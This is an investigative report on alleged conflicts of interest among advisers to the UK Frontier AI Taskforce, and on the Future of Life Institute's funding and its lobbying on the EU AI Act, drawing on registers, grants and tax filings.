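DSIT requires its appointees to declare any private interest, "financial or non-financial", that may conflict with their public duties or may be seen to, including the interests of close family. Appointees breach the rules only if they hide an interest or ignore the conditions the department then sets.

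Those conditions depend on the kind of interest. Under the terms Clifford accepted for a later government post, he had to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest, but he had to leave over a non-financial interest only where it "might suggest a danger of bias".

Belief in effective altruism is hard to fit into this scheme. An adviser who thinks AI could kill everyone has an opinion on the subject, as does one who thinks the danger is nonsense, and a rule excluding both would leave few experts to ask. A grant from an organisation that shares the adviser's opinion is much closer to an interest, because the adviser may want another grant.

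### Hogarth's shares

When he was appointed, Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded Plural, a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the June 2023 appointment notice, he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The notice did not list the companies.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lists holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Hogarth sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to receive no personal gain from the one in Stability AI. He also sold his shares in Faculty, a London AI company with government contracts, although DSIT had judged it to be outside the taskforce's scope.

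The important condition was that DSIT fixed the sale price at the value on the date Hogarth became chair, whenever he sold. If a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £400,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000. This removed any reason for him to raise the price of a company whose models his staff were about to test. Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and to keep inside information from his business contacts. He remained a partner at Plural but withdrew from its decisions about companies directly within the taskforce's scope. The terms made an exception for stakes he held only as a passive minority investor in a fund.

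That deals with most of the financial problem, though a chair could still think well of companies he once chose to back, whatever the price formula. The conflict of interest also involves the AI industry. The Citizens did not allege that Hogarth had any tie to effective altruism, and he had far more power over the taskforce than the people the group did connect to the movement.

### Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

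Christiano had the closest ties to the movement of anyone on the board. The Citizens reported that he had publicly supported effective altruism on its platforms and his own blogs. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens cited Open Philanthropy's own public disclosure of these relationships. Byline Times added that Christiano was a director of Ought, which had received $5 million from the FTX fund in 2022. That money has little to do with the advice Christiano gave a year later. No reply from Christiano to either publication was found.

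Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021. Byline Times asked DSIT whether he still had a financial interest in the company, but DSIT did not respond. The question was fair because OpenAI had promised the taskforce early access to its models for testing, and former employees of AI companies often keep equity.

The taskforce's progress report introduced Christiano as an adviser and also announced a partnership with ARC Evals, the testing arm of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had co-founded the centre, and Karnofsky advised it. According to The Citizens, it had received extensive funding from bodies affiliated with effective altruism. An adviser whose own organisation becomes a partner has an interest to declare under any reading of the British rule.

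Christiano did not necessarily arrange the partnership. ARC Evals was an obvious choice for officials in a hurry because it had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, which few other organisations had done in 2023. The taskforce also signed up the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help develop tests of models' social effects. The progress report does not give the terms of any partnership or record who chose the partners, and without that information nobody can tell whether Christiano's seat on the board made a difference.

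### The Krueger grants

The case against Krueger is mostly about money, so it is the easiest to check. The Citizens listed five grants totalling $2.34 million and wrote that he had "received significant funding from EA bodies". Byline Times turned this into a claim that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million.

The funders' records show where most of the money went: the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) and a grant notice from Open Philanthropy.

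| Funder | Amount listed by The Citizens | What the funder's record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Probably a share of a $16.6 million programme. Good Ventures lists Krueger with the University of Cambridge but gives no individual amounts |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 | $1,000,000 from Jaan Tallinn for Krueger's research group, through the charity Cambridge in America |
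| Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Four years of support for Krueger's research, to Cambridge in America for the university |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | Researchers' salaries and computing at Krueger's new Cambridge laboratory |
| EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 | No record found |

The $880,000 is probably correct, though it differs from Tallinn's $1 million. The Long-Term Future Fund paid first, and it had agreed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund that it would get back the first $120,000 of any later grant to Krueger. The Citizens seem to have subtracted that $120,000 from the $1 million, which avoids counting it twice. They missed a $140,050 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, for its collaboration with Krueger.

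The total is about right, but "personally" is wrong for most of the money. Some $1.33 million went to Krueger's laboratory or to the university for his research. The $1 million from Open Philanthropy very likely did too, since the funder listed him by institution, though his exact share is unconfirmed. The remaining $10,000 is less than half a percent of the total. The mistake is understandable, because the Long-Term Future Fund lists its grant under Krueger's name and notes that the money was unrestricted. But the fund was paying for a laboratory, and it had also looked through a list of his prospective PhD students and asked about the shortage of processors in his department.

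Personal income would have given Krueger a direct financial interest, the kind that requires an adviser to recuse himself. Laboratory funding gives a professor a weaker interest. It pays for his students and equipment, his reputation depends on what they produce, and he will need more money when it runs out. A professor with such funding who helps a government choose its research programme should declare the grants, because an outsider could reasonably see a conflict. The public record does not show whether Krueger declared his grants, and no reply from him to the investigation was found.

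The grants with recorded dates were made in 2021 and 2022, a year or more before the taskforce existed, so the stronger accusation that the funders were paying for a government adviser can't be true of those grants. The Long-Term Future Fund said it chose Krueger because he already had a strong record in AI safety research.

The Citizens also asked why the government had not picked researchers "with a different outlook". The Long-Term Future Fund had given a partial explanation in its 2021 report on the Krueger grant. It said that a large fraction of people working on AI safety had been influenced by effective altruism, and called this a failure to reach the much larger pool of AI researchers outside the movement. A government seeking AI safety specialists in the summer of 2023 was therefore likely to find people with EA ties, whether or not any donor lobbied for them. Ministers were still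 responsible for looking more widely, and a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) shows that they accepted this in principle. Asked that October why the government had disbanded its earlier AI Council, the minister Paul Scully replied that members' terms had ended and that DSIT would recruit a wider group "to expand the diversity of input".

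### Clifford, Bengio and Google

The investigation turned to a different subject when it discussed Clifford and Bengio. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology businesses, and had taken a sabbatical from it to represent Sunak at the summit. The Citizens reported that Entrepreneur First raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, who had also invested in 2017. Byline Times added that Clifford had praised Hassabis extensively.

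The Citizens called Clifford "deep in Google money", which overstates its evidence. It named two individuals, not Google, as investors in Clifford's company. Their investment did not give him a stake in any company of theirs. He had a reason to keep his investors happy, and a more concrete interest in any policy that raised the value of the start-ups his company had backed.

*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), contains one link to EA funding, which The Citizens did not mention. A member of Clifford's family, who was seconded to DSIT for a time, was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received Open Philanthropy grants. Clifford declared this as a family interest, as the British rule defines it, but it is weak evidence for calling him EA-linked. The register also shows that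 he owned shares in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chairs. The rules don't forbid this, but it suggests how small the circle of advisers was.

The complaint about Bengio is that Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, accepted $10 million from Google in three grants between 2016 and 2022. The Citizens added that Bengio had co-founded Element AI, and that ServiceNow, which bought it, does business with the NHS and other British public bodies. Byline Times did not mention ServiceNow, and conceded that Mila's reliance on Google might reflect a wider decline in public research funding.

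Bengio's public positions give little sign that Google's money shaped his advice. Six months before he joined the board, he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. On joining, he said in a statement carried by UKTN (2023) that there had been massive investment in AI's capabilities but "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public". Mila did have money from an EA-linked funder, a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy that Krueger had helped to find. The Citizens counted the grant as evidence against Krueger but did not raise it in the passage on Bengio. No reply to the investigation from Clifford or Bengio was found.

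The investigation therefore contains two arguments. The first, based on Christiano and Krueger, is that the taskforce included people from a movement worried about extinction. The second, based on Clifford and Bengio, is that it included people from the technology industry, though Hogarth would have been a better example than either. The Citizens connected the two by arguing that talk of catastrophe benefits the companies. Without that connection, the arguments imply opposite biases, since someone who fears extinction would want the taskforce to be strict with Google and OpenAI, while an investor with money in AI companies would usually want it to be lenient.

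### What the department disclosed

DSIT was slow to release the information needed to check for conflicts. In the progress report's only sentence on the subject, DSIT said that all taskforce appointments would follow its normal conflicts policy and that the standard rules on later jobs would apply when members left. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice and got no answer.

On 22 September 2023 the Conservative peer Tina Stowell wrote to ask how the government was handling Hogarth's interests. The permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that they had been fully reviewed and that both sides had signed a statement of the measures. The permanent secretary offered a summary but withheld the statement as "commercially sensitive".

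In September 2024 someone used the Freedom of Information Act to ask about Clifford's shareholding in Faculty. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released part of the information on 10 October (*Response*, 2024) and first published Clifford's register of interests the same day. It published Hogarth's eight days later, sixteen months after he took the job. The timing suggests that the request prompted the publication of both registers. No published register was found for Christiano, Krueger or Bengio.

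Clifford's register was also incomplete. It lists about 40 direct shareholdings, including Entrepreneur First, but not the companies in which Entrepreneur First owns stakes. The British newsletter Democracy for Sale obtained a fuller list through another information request. Its investigation, *Revealed*, counted 449 of those companies, which brought Clifford's interests to nearly 500 technology firms. A separate Democracy for Sale report, *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment*, alleged that he had left out a role at a fund connected with Hakluyt, a corporate intelligence firm. No reply from Clifford on that point was found. The minister Feryal Clark said for the government that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed conditions with the permanent secretary, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025).

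Those detailed conditions cover a post that Clifford took in January 2025. The register lists no conditions for his work on the summit or for the advisory board. The accusations are about 2023, and for that year the public knows how the government handled the chair's interests but almost nothing about how it handled anyone else's.

### Later posts and the move to Anthropic

Most of the taskforce's leading figures stayed in public work. Hogarth remained chair as the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. His term was due to end in December 2025. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review announced at Bletchley. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. In 2024, the US Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at the American AI Safety Institute.

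Clifford's career did not go the way one would expect if the EA allegation were true. In 2024 the new Labour government asked him to lead a review of the economic opportunities in AI, and in January 2025 he became Keir Starmer's unpaid adviser on the same subject. UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister’s AI advisor* (2025) reported his announcement that he would leave that post at the end of July 2025 for family reasons. Throughout this period, he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk scientific research with public money.

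On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had hired Clifford. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would lead the company's dealings with governments outside North America and planned to keep chairing ARIA. Clifford said that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how AI is built and used, and that Anthropic took this seriously. Anthropic defended the appointment by saying that he would stay out of any matter involving the company, that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to this, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on programme spending (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

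Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September. She also asked whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to solve. openDemocracy gave the most specific reason for concern, which was that Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026 and the chair of ARIA sees confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy next. Recusal doesn't help much with that, because the chair has already read the valuable information.

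Clifford resigned within the week. He did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, he said in a post quoted in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He told openDemocracy's writer that nobody had asked him to resign. Stan (2026) noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards had lasted five days.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), gave the government's account on 18 September. Officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed the safeguards in August, so they had cleared the arrangement before it became public on 2 September. Clifford would stay as chair until 6 November, not for the six months that openDemocracy had reported, and ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time. McDonald had also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts.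 He did not answer Onwurah's question about whether a conflict could be too serious to manage.

A job in 2026 is poor evidence of anyone's motives in 2023, and critics of this job objected to an AI company's influence, not a philanthropic movement's. It does show a gap in the registers, which record what advisers own but not where they might want to work next.

The argument over ARIA also drew attention away from Clifford's role as vice chair of the AI Safety Institute's advisory board, which matters more for AI policy. The institute succeeded the taskforce, to which Anthropic had promised early access to its models. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), dated January, still listed him in that role. The entry may have been out of date, since it used the institute's old name and also listed him as the Prime Minister's adviser, a post he had said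 he would leave in July 2025. McDonald's letter dealt only with ARIA, and no public statement was found on whether Clifford still held the institute role when he joined Anthropic.

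## What did the Future of Life Institute do in Brussels, and who paid for it?

From 2021 the Future of Life Institute lobbied openly for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. It had two or three staff in Brussels. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, and the European Parliament later adopted drafts that included much of what it asked for. The case for donor influence is stronger here than in Britain, because the Council changed course after the institute had begun asking for the change and before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. By 2022 the institute was funded almost entirely by Vitalik Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency, although the press that year described it as a Musk-backed lobby.

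### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate how people use AI. It banned a few uses and listed others as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams. Providers of high-risk systems had to test them, document them and make human oversight possible. Almost all other systems had light duties or none. A system's category depended mainly on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider had in mind.

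A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a text model that can draft letters, translate and write code, and a small software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The ranking tool is high-risk, so the small firm must show that the tool is accurate and check it for bias. The company that trained the model has no such duties because it never intended the model for hiring, even though the bias may come from training data that only that company has seen.

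In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed in the first redraft of the law that general-purpose systems should not be covered merely because someone had put them on the market. Max Tegmark, the physicist who is the institute's president, spoke against the exemption at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* that Tegmark wanted general-purpose systems to meet Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission had written that standard for high-risk systems, and the institute wanted to extend it to the companies that developed the models.

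### The Brussels team

Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined the institute in May 2021 and led its work in Europe, with Risto Uuk as policy researcher. In January 2022 they answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly to recruit a third person. *AMA* (Brakel and Uuk, 2022) lists their work up to then: a position paper and a website on the AI Act, comments to the Commission on liability for AI, and a paper on manipulation. They had also approached several governments, including Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, though a team of two could not cover many capitals.

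Recruiting on the effective altruism movement's forum is a documented but mild tie to the movement. Another is a reply that left the question of how fast AI would progress to "other people in this community".

The institute described its aims a little differently to different readers. On the forum, its first priority in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *About us* page on the AI Act website gives the priority as to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". The institute's worry about extinction was publicly known and journalists wrote about it, though a critic could still call the difference in wording concealment. The same page states that the institute "works closely with leading AI developers" on its policy positions, which makes it harder to describe its work as a campaign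 against the industry.

Brakel and Uuk argued that people who cared about bias had their own reason to want general-purpose models regulated, since a flaw in a model can pass into products built on it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, had issued a statement on the Act that dealt with bias, discrimination and fairness, and Brakel and Uuk had backed it. This was a sensible way to find allies, but it makes the institute's own effect harder to isolate because the allies were asking for some of the same things.

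### What it asked for and what the drafts contained

The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament followed in June 2023. Both moved closer to the institute's position on general-purpose AI, but only the Parliament did so on manipulation.

| The institute's request | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI | No mention of it | Covered if the system could serve a high-risk use | Separate duties for foundation models |
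| Apply Article 15 to it | High-risk systems only | Yes, once the Commission had adapted the rules | A similar duty, written for foundation models |
| Ban more than "subliminal" manipulation | Subliminal techniques only | Subliminal techniques only | Adds purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Count manipulation's harm to society | Physical or psychological harm to a person | Physical or psychological harm to a person | Significant harm to a person or a group |

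The Council agreed in principle that the duties should apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would first have to write further rules on how they applied. A provider could also avoid the duties by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

The Parliament went further. Its definition of a foundation model, quoted in Bareis (2023), *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, did not depend on the model's eventual use. Providers would have had to document a model's data sources, capabilities, limits and foreseeable risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) noted this requirement with approval during that autumn's dispute over whether to keep such rules. Providers would also have had to achieve suitable levels of several qualities, including "corrigibility", which AI safety researchers use to mean that a system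 does not resist correction by people. The word is unusual in legislation and suggests that somebody familiar with the field helped write the draft, though not necessarily somebody from the institute.

Brakel had argued that the word "subliminal" left loopholes in the proposed ban on manipulation. By late 2022 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, was pushing for a broader ban, and the Parliament adopted one. Its version covered harm to groups, which is narrower than the institute's idea of harm to society, such as damage to public debate.

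### Did the institute change the drafts?

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious rival explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in its investigation *Coded for Privileged Access* that the launch put general-purpose AI "squarely on the political agenda". That fits the Parliament's text, which MEPs negotiated over the following months.

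ChatGPT's release doesn't explain the Council's change of position on general-purpose systems. France took over the Council presidency from Slovenia in January 2022 and proposed replacing the exemption for these systems with duties in May, six months before ChatGPT came out. The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's final text before the release, and ministers adopted it the week after.

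France was one of the governments that Brakel and Uuk had already approached in January. The timing would support a claim of influence, because the draft before the contact included an exemption and the draft after it did not. However, no French official's account of the change has come to light, and the government could have reached the same conclusion as the lobbyists independently. Tegmark's hearing was at the Parliament, so it is weak evidence about what influenced the Council.

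Other groups wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory complained that technology companies had secured "regulatory carve-outs" for some of their key AI products. The AI Now Institute, which later signed the open letter against the Bletchley agenda, argued in an April 2023 policy brief that the Act should not exclude general-purpose AI. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, objected to leaving the burden on firms that build on other companies' models. These groups would probably have pressed the Parliament to act even without the Future of Life Institute. But their statements came after May 2022, so they are not evidence that anyone else would have persuaded the French.

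The institute funded at least one of its allies. The Future Society, a non-profit that InfluenceWatch lists among the institute's key collaborators, received €365,000 from it in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of that group's entry in the EU register. An official who heard a similar argument from both groups might have assumed they were independent, although one partly funded the other.

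The institute probably helped get general-purpose AI into the Council's text. Its influence on the Parliament's rules on foundation models is less clear, because so many other people wanted those rules after ChatGPT came out.

### The 2022 profile

In November 2022 Politico profiled the institute's Brussels operation. According to a summary by NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, the profile described a lobbying group backed by Elon Musk and linked to a "controversial ideology popular among tech billionaires", meaning effective altruism. The summary includes no reply from the institute about that link.

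Politico reported that the institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Some people worried that it drew attention to unlikely threats, but most agreed that it had been effective. Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right MEP Axel Voss on the Act, called the team "rather pragmatic" and credited it with legal and technical expertise, but thought it was sometimes "a bit too worried about technology".

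Zenner's opinion is useful because he worked on the law and had no evident reason to flatter the institute. It shows that the institute had access and a good reputation. In the passages NEWS.am reproduced, he did not say that any clause would have been different without the institute. Politico made that kind of claim in its broader statement about influence, but the summary doesn't include the drafts or conversations behind it.

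Google and Microsoft had a clear reason to oppose the new duties, which would have fallen on them as makers of such models. Brakel told Politico that AI safety failures had already happened, rather than arguing from distant catastrophe. He cited plane crashes in which nobody could overrule the autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on algorithms trained to maximise engagement.

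Politico's profile suggested that lawmakers might become nervous about talking to a group Musk had funded, because he had just bought Twitter and begun mass layoffs there.

### Musk's grant and Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes Musk's early grant as seed money for the first academic grant programme in AI safety, but does not give the amount. The institute's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show about $13.5 million in contributions from all donors between 2014 and 2020, so the grant could not have been larger than that.

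In 2021 the institute recorded contributions of $670.5 million, about fifty times the total for the previous seven years. InfluenceWatch puts Buterin's part at $665.8 million, which would leave about $4.7 million from everyone else. Some of that may have come from the Musk Foundation, which InfluenceWatch lists as a funder without giving a date or an amount. In 2022, the year of the Politico profile, the institute received $21,898 from all its donors.

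"Musk-backed" was therefore true of the institute's history but misleading about its finances. Even $4.7 million would have covered the Brussels team for nearly ten years at its 2024 cost, so nobody can prove whose money paid Brakel's salary. But the institute had over half a billion dollars and did not need Musk's money to keep two or three people in Brussels. It is also unclear whether the gift was the reason for hiring them, because the available records do not show whether the institute decided to open an office before the tokens arrived.

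The Future of Life Institute got less cash for the tokens than the $665.8 million at which the gift was valued. Selling a very large holding of a cryptocurrency tends to push its price down. The institute's tax filings and accounts do not list the token sales separately, so the proceeds can only be estimated. The 2021 filing shows a net loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. If the institute sold all the tokens that year and the whole loss came from them, they sold for about $542 million. The 2022 filing shows another $90 million lost on sales, and the institute's *Statements of Financial Position* put that year's total investment loss at $150.8 million, including falls in the value of assets it had not sold. If that entire loss also came from the tokens, they brought in only about $390 million. The actual amount was probably closer to $542 million, because the institute had moved a good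 deal of money into ordinary securities by 2022, a bad year for markets generally.

### Where the gift went

The institute's funds fell from $537 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later, mainly because it gave away $372.7 million. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a database of charitable grants, lists the largest identifiable grant as $162.6 million to establish a sister organisation, the Lightcone Foundation. Lightcone's first tax return, reproduced by Siviq, shows the same sum arriving in 2022 from related organisations. Lightcone's four directors, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, were all also directors or officers of the institute.

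Lightcone now pays for nearly everything the institute does. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a $21.05 million grant to the institute, and the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments worth exactly the same amount for 2024. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45.2 million, more than 99% of the institute's income that year, according to the institute's *Financial Statements*. The institute is in effect drawing on an endowment that its own leaders control, and most of that endowment very likely came from Buterin's tokens.

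Because Buterin has already handed over the money, he can't threaten to withhold it if the institute's lobbyists in Brussels take a line he dislikes. But the institute also has little need to please anyone else, including new donors or members, so critics who call it unaccountable have a point regardless of his views.

The institute calls the 2021 gift "unconditional" and says that Buterin has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". This is consistent with its accounts, in which it classed all its net assets as free of donor restrictions at the end of every year from 2022 to 2025. Lightcone, however, classed its own $147.7 million as restricted at the end of 2022. That restriction may simply reflect Lightcone's duty to support another sister body, the Future of Life Foundation, and is not evidence that Buterin imposed terms.

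The institute acknowledges that Tallinn has donated and that he has a say in its decisions as a board member, subject to the same conflict rules as the other four. It says that "no other donor past or present" influences its positions, which concedes that he can. Tallinn's board seat is therefore more relevant than Musk's old grant to whether a donor had a say in the Brussels work.

The institute also refuses money from governments, large technology companies and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. The published rule covers companies but barely addresses individuals who own shares in them. The institute received fairly little money from funders tied to effective altruism. The EA Forum, the movement's own site, lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Open Philanthropy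 money would have mattered before 2021, when it could have been about a seventh of all the money the institute had ever raised.

### What the registers record

Since September 2021, organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to give a lobbying budget in the EU Transparency Register, according to LobbyFacts' notes on The Future Society. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless volunteered a figure for 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026), an entry in an online database that uses an AI model to check its facts, quotes the institute's register statement that it spent €446,619 a year on EU advocacy, including salaries and payments to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. The check also found that the register listed 3.25 full-time posts shared among six people, whereas the database had listed 2.5 posts and five people. Both register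 figures are widely repeated, but they are the institute's own and describe 2024, after the main negotiations on the AI Act had ended.

| Year | Staff on EU work | Declared EU spending | Contributions received | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | None | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2021 | 2 | No figure found | $670.5 million | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | 3 | No figure found | $0.02 million | $379.0 million |
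| 2023 | No figure found | No figure found | $4.9 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | 3.25 full-time posts | €446,619 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | No figure found | No figure found | $45.2 million | $46.2 million |

The staff numbers for 2021 and 2022 come from Brakel and Uuk and from NEWS.am. Brussels accounted for about 3% of the institute's spending in 2024, though the same sum would have used up its entire budget in 2020.

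InfluenceWatch, citing the register, reports that the institute declared an income of $624,714 for 2023, of which $600,000 came from one person. The audited accounts show $4,874,714. The difference of $4.25 million equals the value of investments that the institute received as gifts that year. The institute had stated in the register that Buterin's donation covered the rest of its deficit, so it seems to have treated the $4.25 million as a withdrawal from its endowment and left it out of income. The register therefore showed roughly where the money came from, but put the institute's income at about an eighth of the audited figure.

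The institute also appears in the German parliament's lobby register. Its entry for 2025, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), reports zero euros and zero full-time staff for lobbying, but names three people who lobby directly and describes meetings with members of the Bundestag. The work may have been so occasional that the totals rounded down to zero, but a researcher who relied on them would conclude that the institute did no lobbying in Germany.

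### Compared with the technology industry

In 2021, Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that the technology industry spent €97 million a year lobbying the EU. Its later estimates with the campaign group LobbyControl were €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). These three estimates are about 217, 253 and 338 times the institute's €446,619. The 2023 comparison is the most useful because it is closest in time to both the Act and the institute's figure.

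The industry also had far more lobbyists than the institute. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a report on the 2025 research, puts the industry's total at the equivalent of 890 full-time staff, about 274 times the institute's 3.25. Meta alone declared spending €10 million a year, over twenty times what the institute spent.

A newer, smaller figure has been circulating since June 2026. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) puts lobbying spending by digital companies at €73 million a year. It counts only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million, so the smaller figure does not mean that the industry halved its lobbying.

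These ratios have errors in both directions. Companies declare their spending in bands, and the campaigners generally took the bottom of each band, so the industry's true total is probably higher. But the total covers lobbying on every EU law that affects technology companies, including the major laws on online platforms and digital markets, while the institute worked mainly on AI. If a tenth of the industry's €113 million had gone on AI, which is only a guess, the ratio would fall from 253 to about 25. Adding the institute's grant to The Future Society to its own spending would nearly halve the ratio again, but the companies would still have spent far more.

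Even an accurate ratio would not show who had more influence. Two well-prepared people can have a lot of influence on a subject that few others have studied. The first competent memo about a gap in a draft law probably adds much more than yet another company meeting about platform rules. In early 2022, Brakel and Uuk described the lack of people working on their issues as the biggest bottleneck in EU AI policy.

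Spending figures also don't capture access that costs very little. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three European commissioners in a single day. The institute had useful contacts too, though at a lower level. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) reported that Brakel spoke in November 2022 on a panel about general-purpose AI with Kilian Gross, the head of the Commission's AI unit, and Brando Benifei, who was leading the Parliament's work on the Act with Tudorache. Dentons Global Advisors hosted the panel, and the institute later declared payments to the consultancy. Speaking on a panel is ordinary lobbying, and the Ada Lovelace Institute also had a seat on this one.

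Records of what lobbyists said would be better evidence than budgets, but the Commission didn't begin publishing minutes of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists until five months after the AI Act became law. Euronews (2025) reported that publication began in January 2025 and that the Commission also extended the duty to disclose from about 400 officials to about 1,500.

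## How was the allegation used in the 2023 fight over foundation models?

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to take foundation models out of the AI Act, while the Future of Life Institute campaigned to keep them in. Opponents of the rules could easily have pointed to the institute's donors, but very few seem to have done so, and no example from an elected politician has come to light. Accusations about hidden interests were common that winter, but most accusers were talking about Mistral, a French start-up whose chief lobbyist had been the country's digital minister until the year before. Binding rules survived, though they were weaker than the Parliament wanted, and the donor-funded groups deserve only a small part of the credit.

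### The tiered proposal

The Parliament and the Council had different rules for general-purpose AI and had to agree on one text in trilogues, the closed final talks between their negotiators and the Commission's. The Parliament had already softened its position. In March its lead negotiators, Tudorache and Benifei, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and the German MEP Axel Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". By June, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), MEPs had switched to separate duties for foundation models, and these models would not count as high-risk by default.

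In October, negotiators took up a two-tier plan backed by Spain, which chaired the Council. All developers of foundation models would have some basic duties. Developers of the most powerful ones would also have to let testers attack a model before release to test its safeguards, and let outsiders audit it afterwards. One draft described the upper tier as models whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood".

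Groups with little in common supported some version of tiered rules. People worried about catastrophe wanted extra rules for the strongest models. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* noted that the Spanish text contained key elements of a proposal the group had made in July, mainly to protect open-source developers. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported that negotiators were discussing tiers, Microsoft said it wanted the Act to cover "only the most capable category of models", which would have exempted all less capable ones. Google wanted negotiators to drop the upper tier, which it compared to regulating how a car is built instead of running crash tests.

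At a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). But at a Council working group on 9 November, some governments spoke against any rules for foundation models, Tech Policy Press reported. The next day, the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate from the other governments (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2023). Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the law a 10% chance at best.

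### The Franco-German-Italian paper

About a week later the press obtained a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines (Agence Europe). Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first, and that governments would create them only after systematic breaches of the codes, followed by an analysis and an impact assessment.

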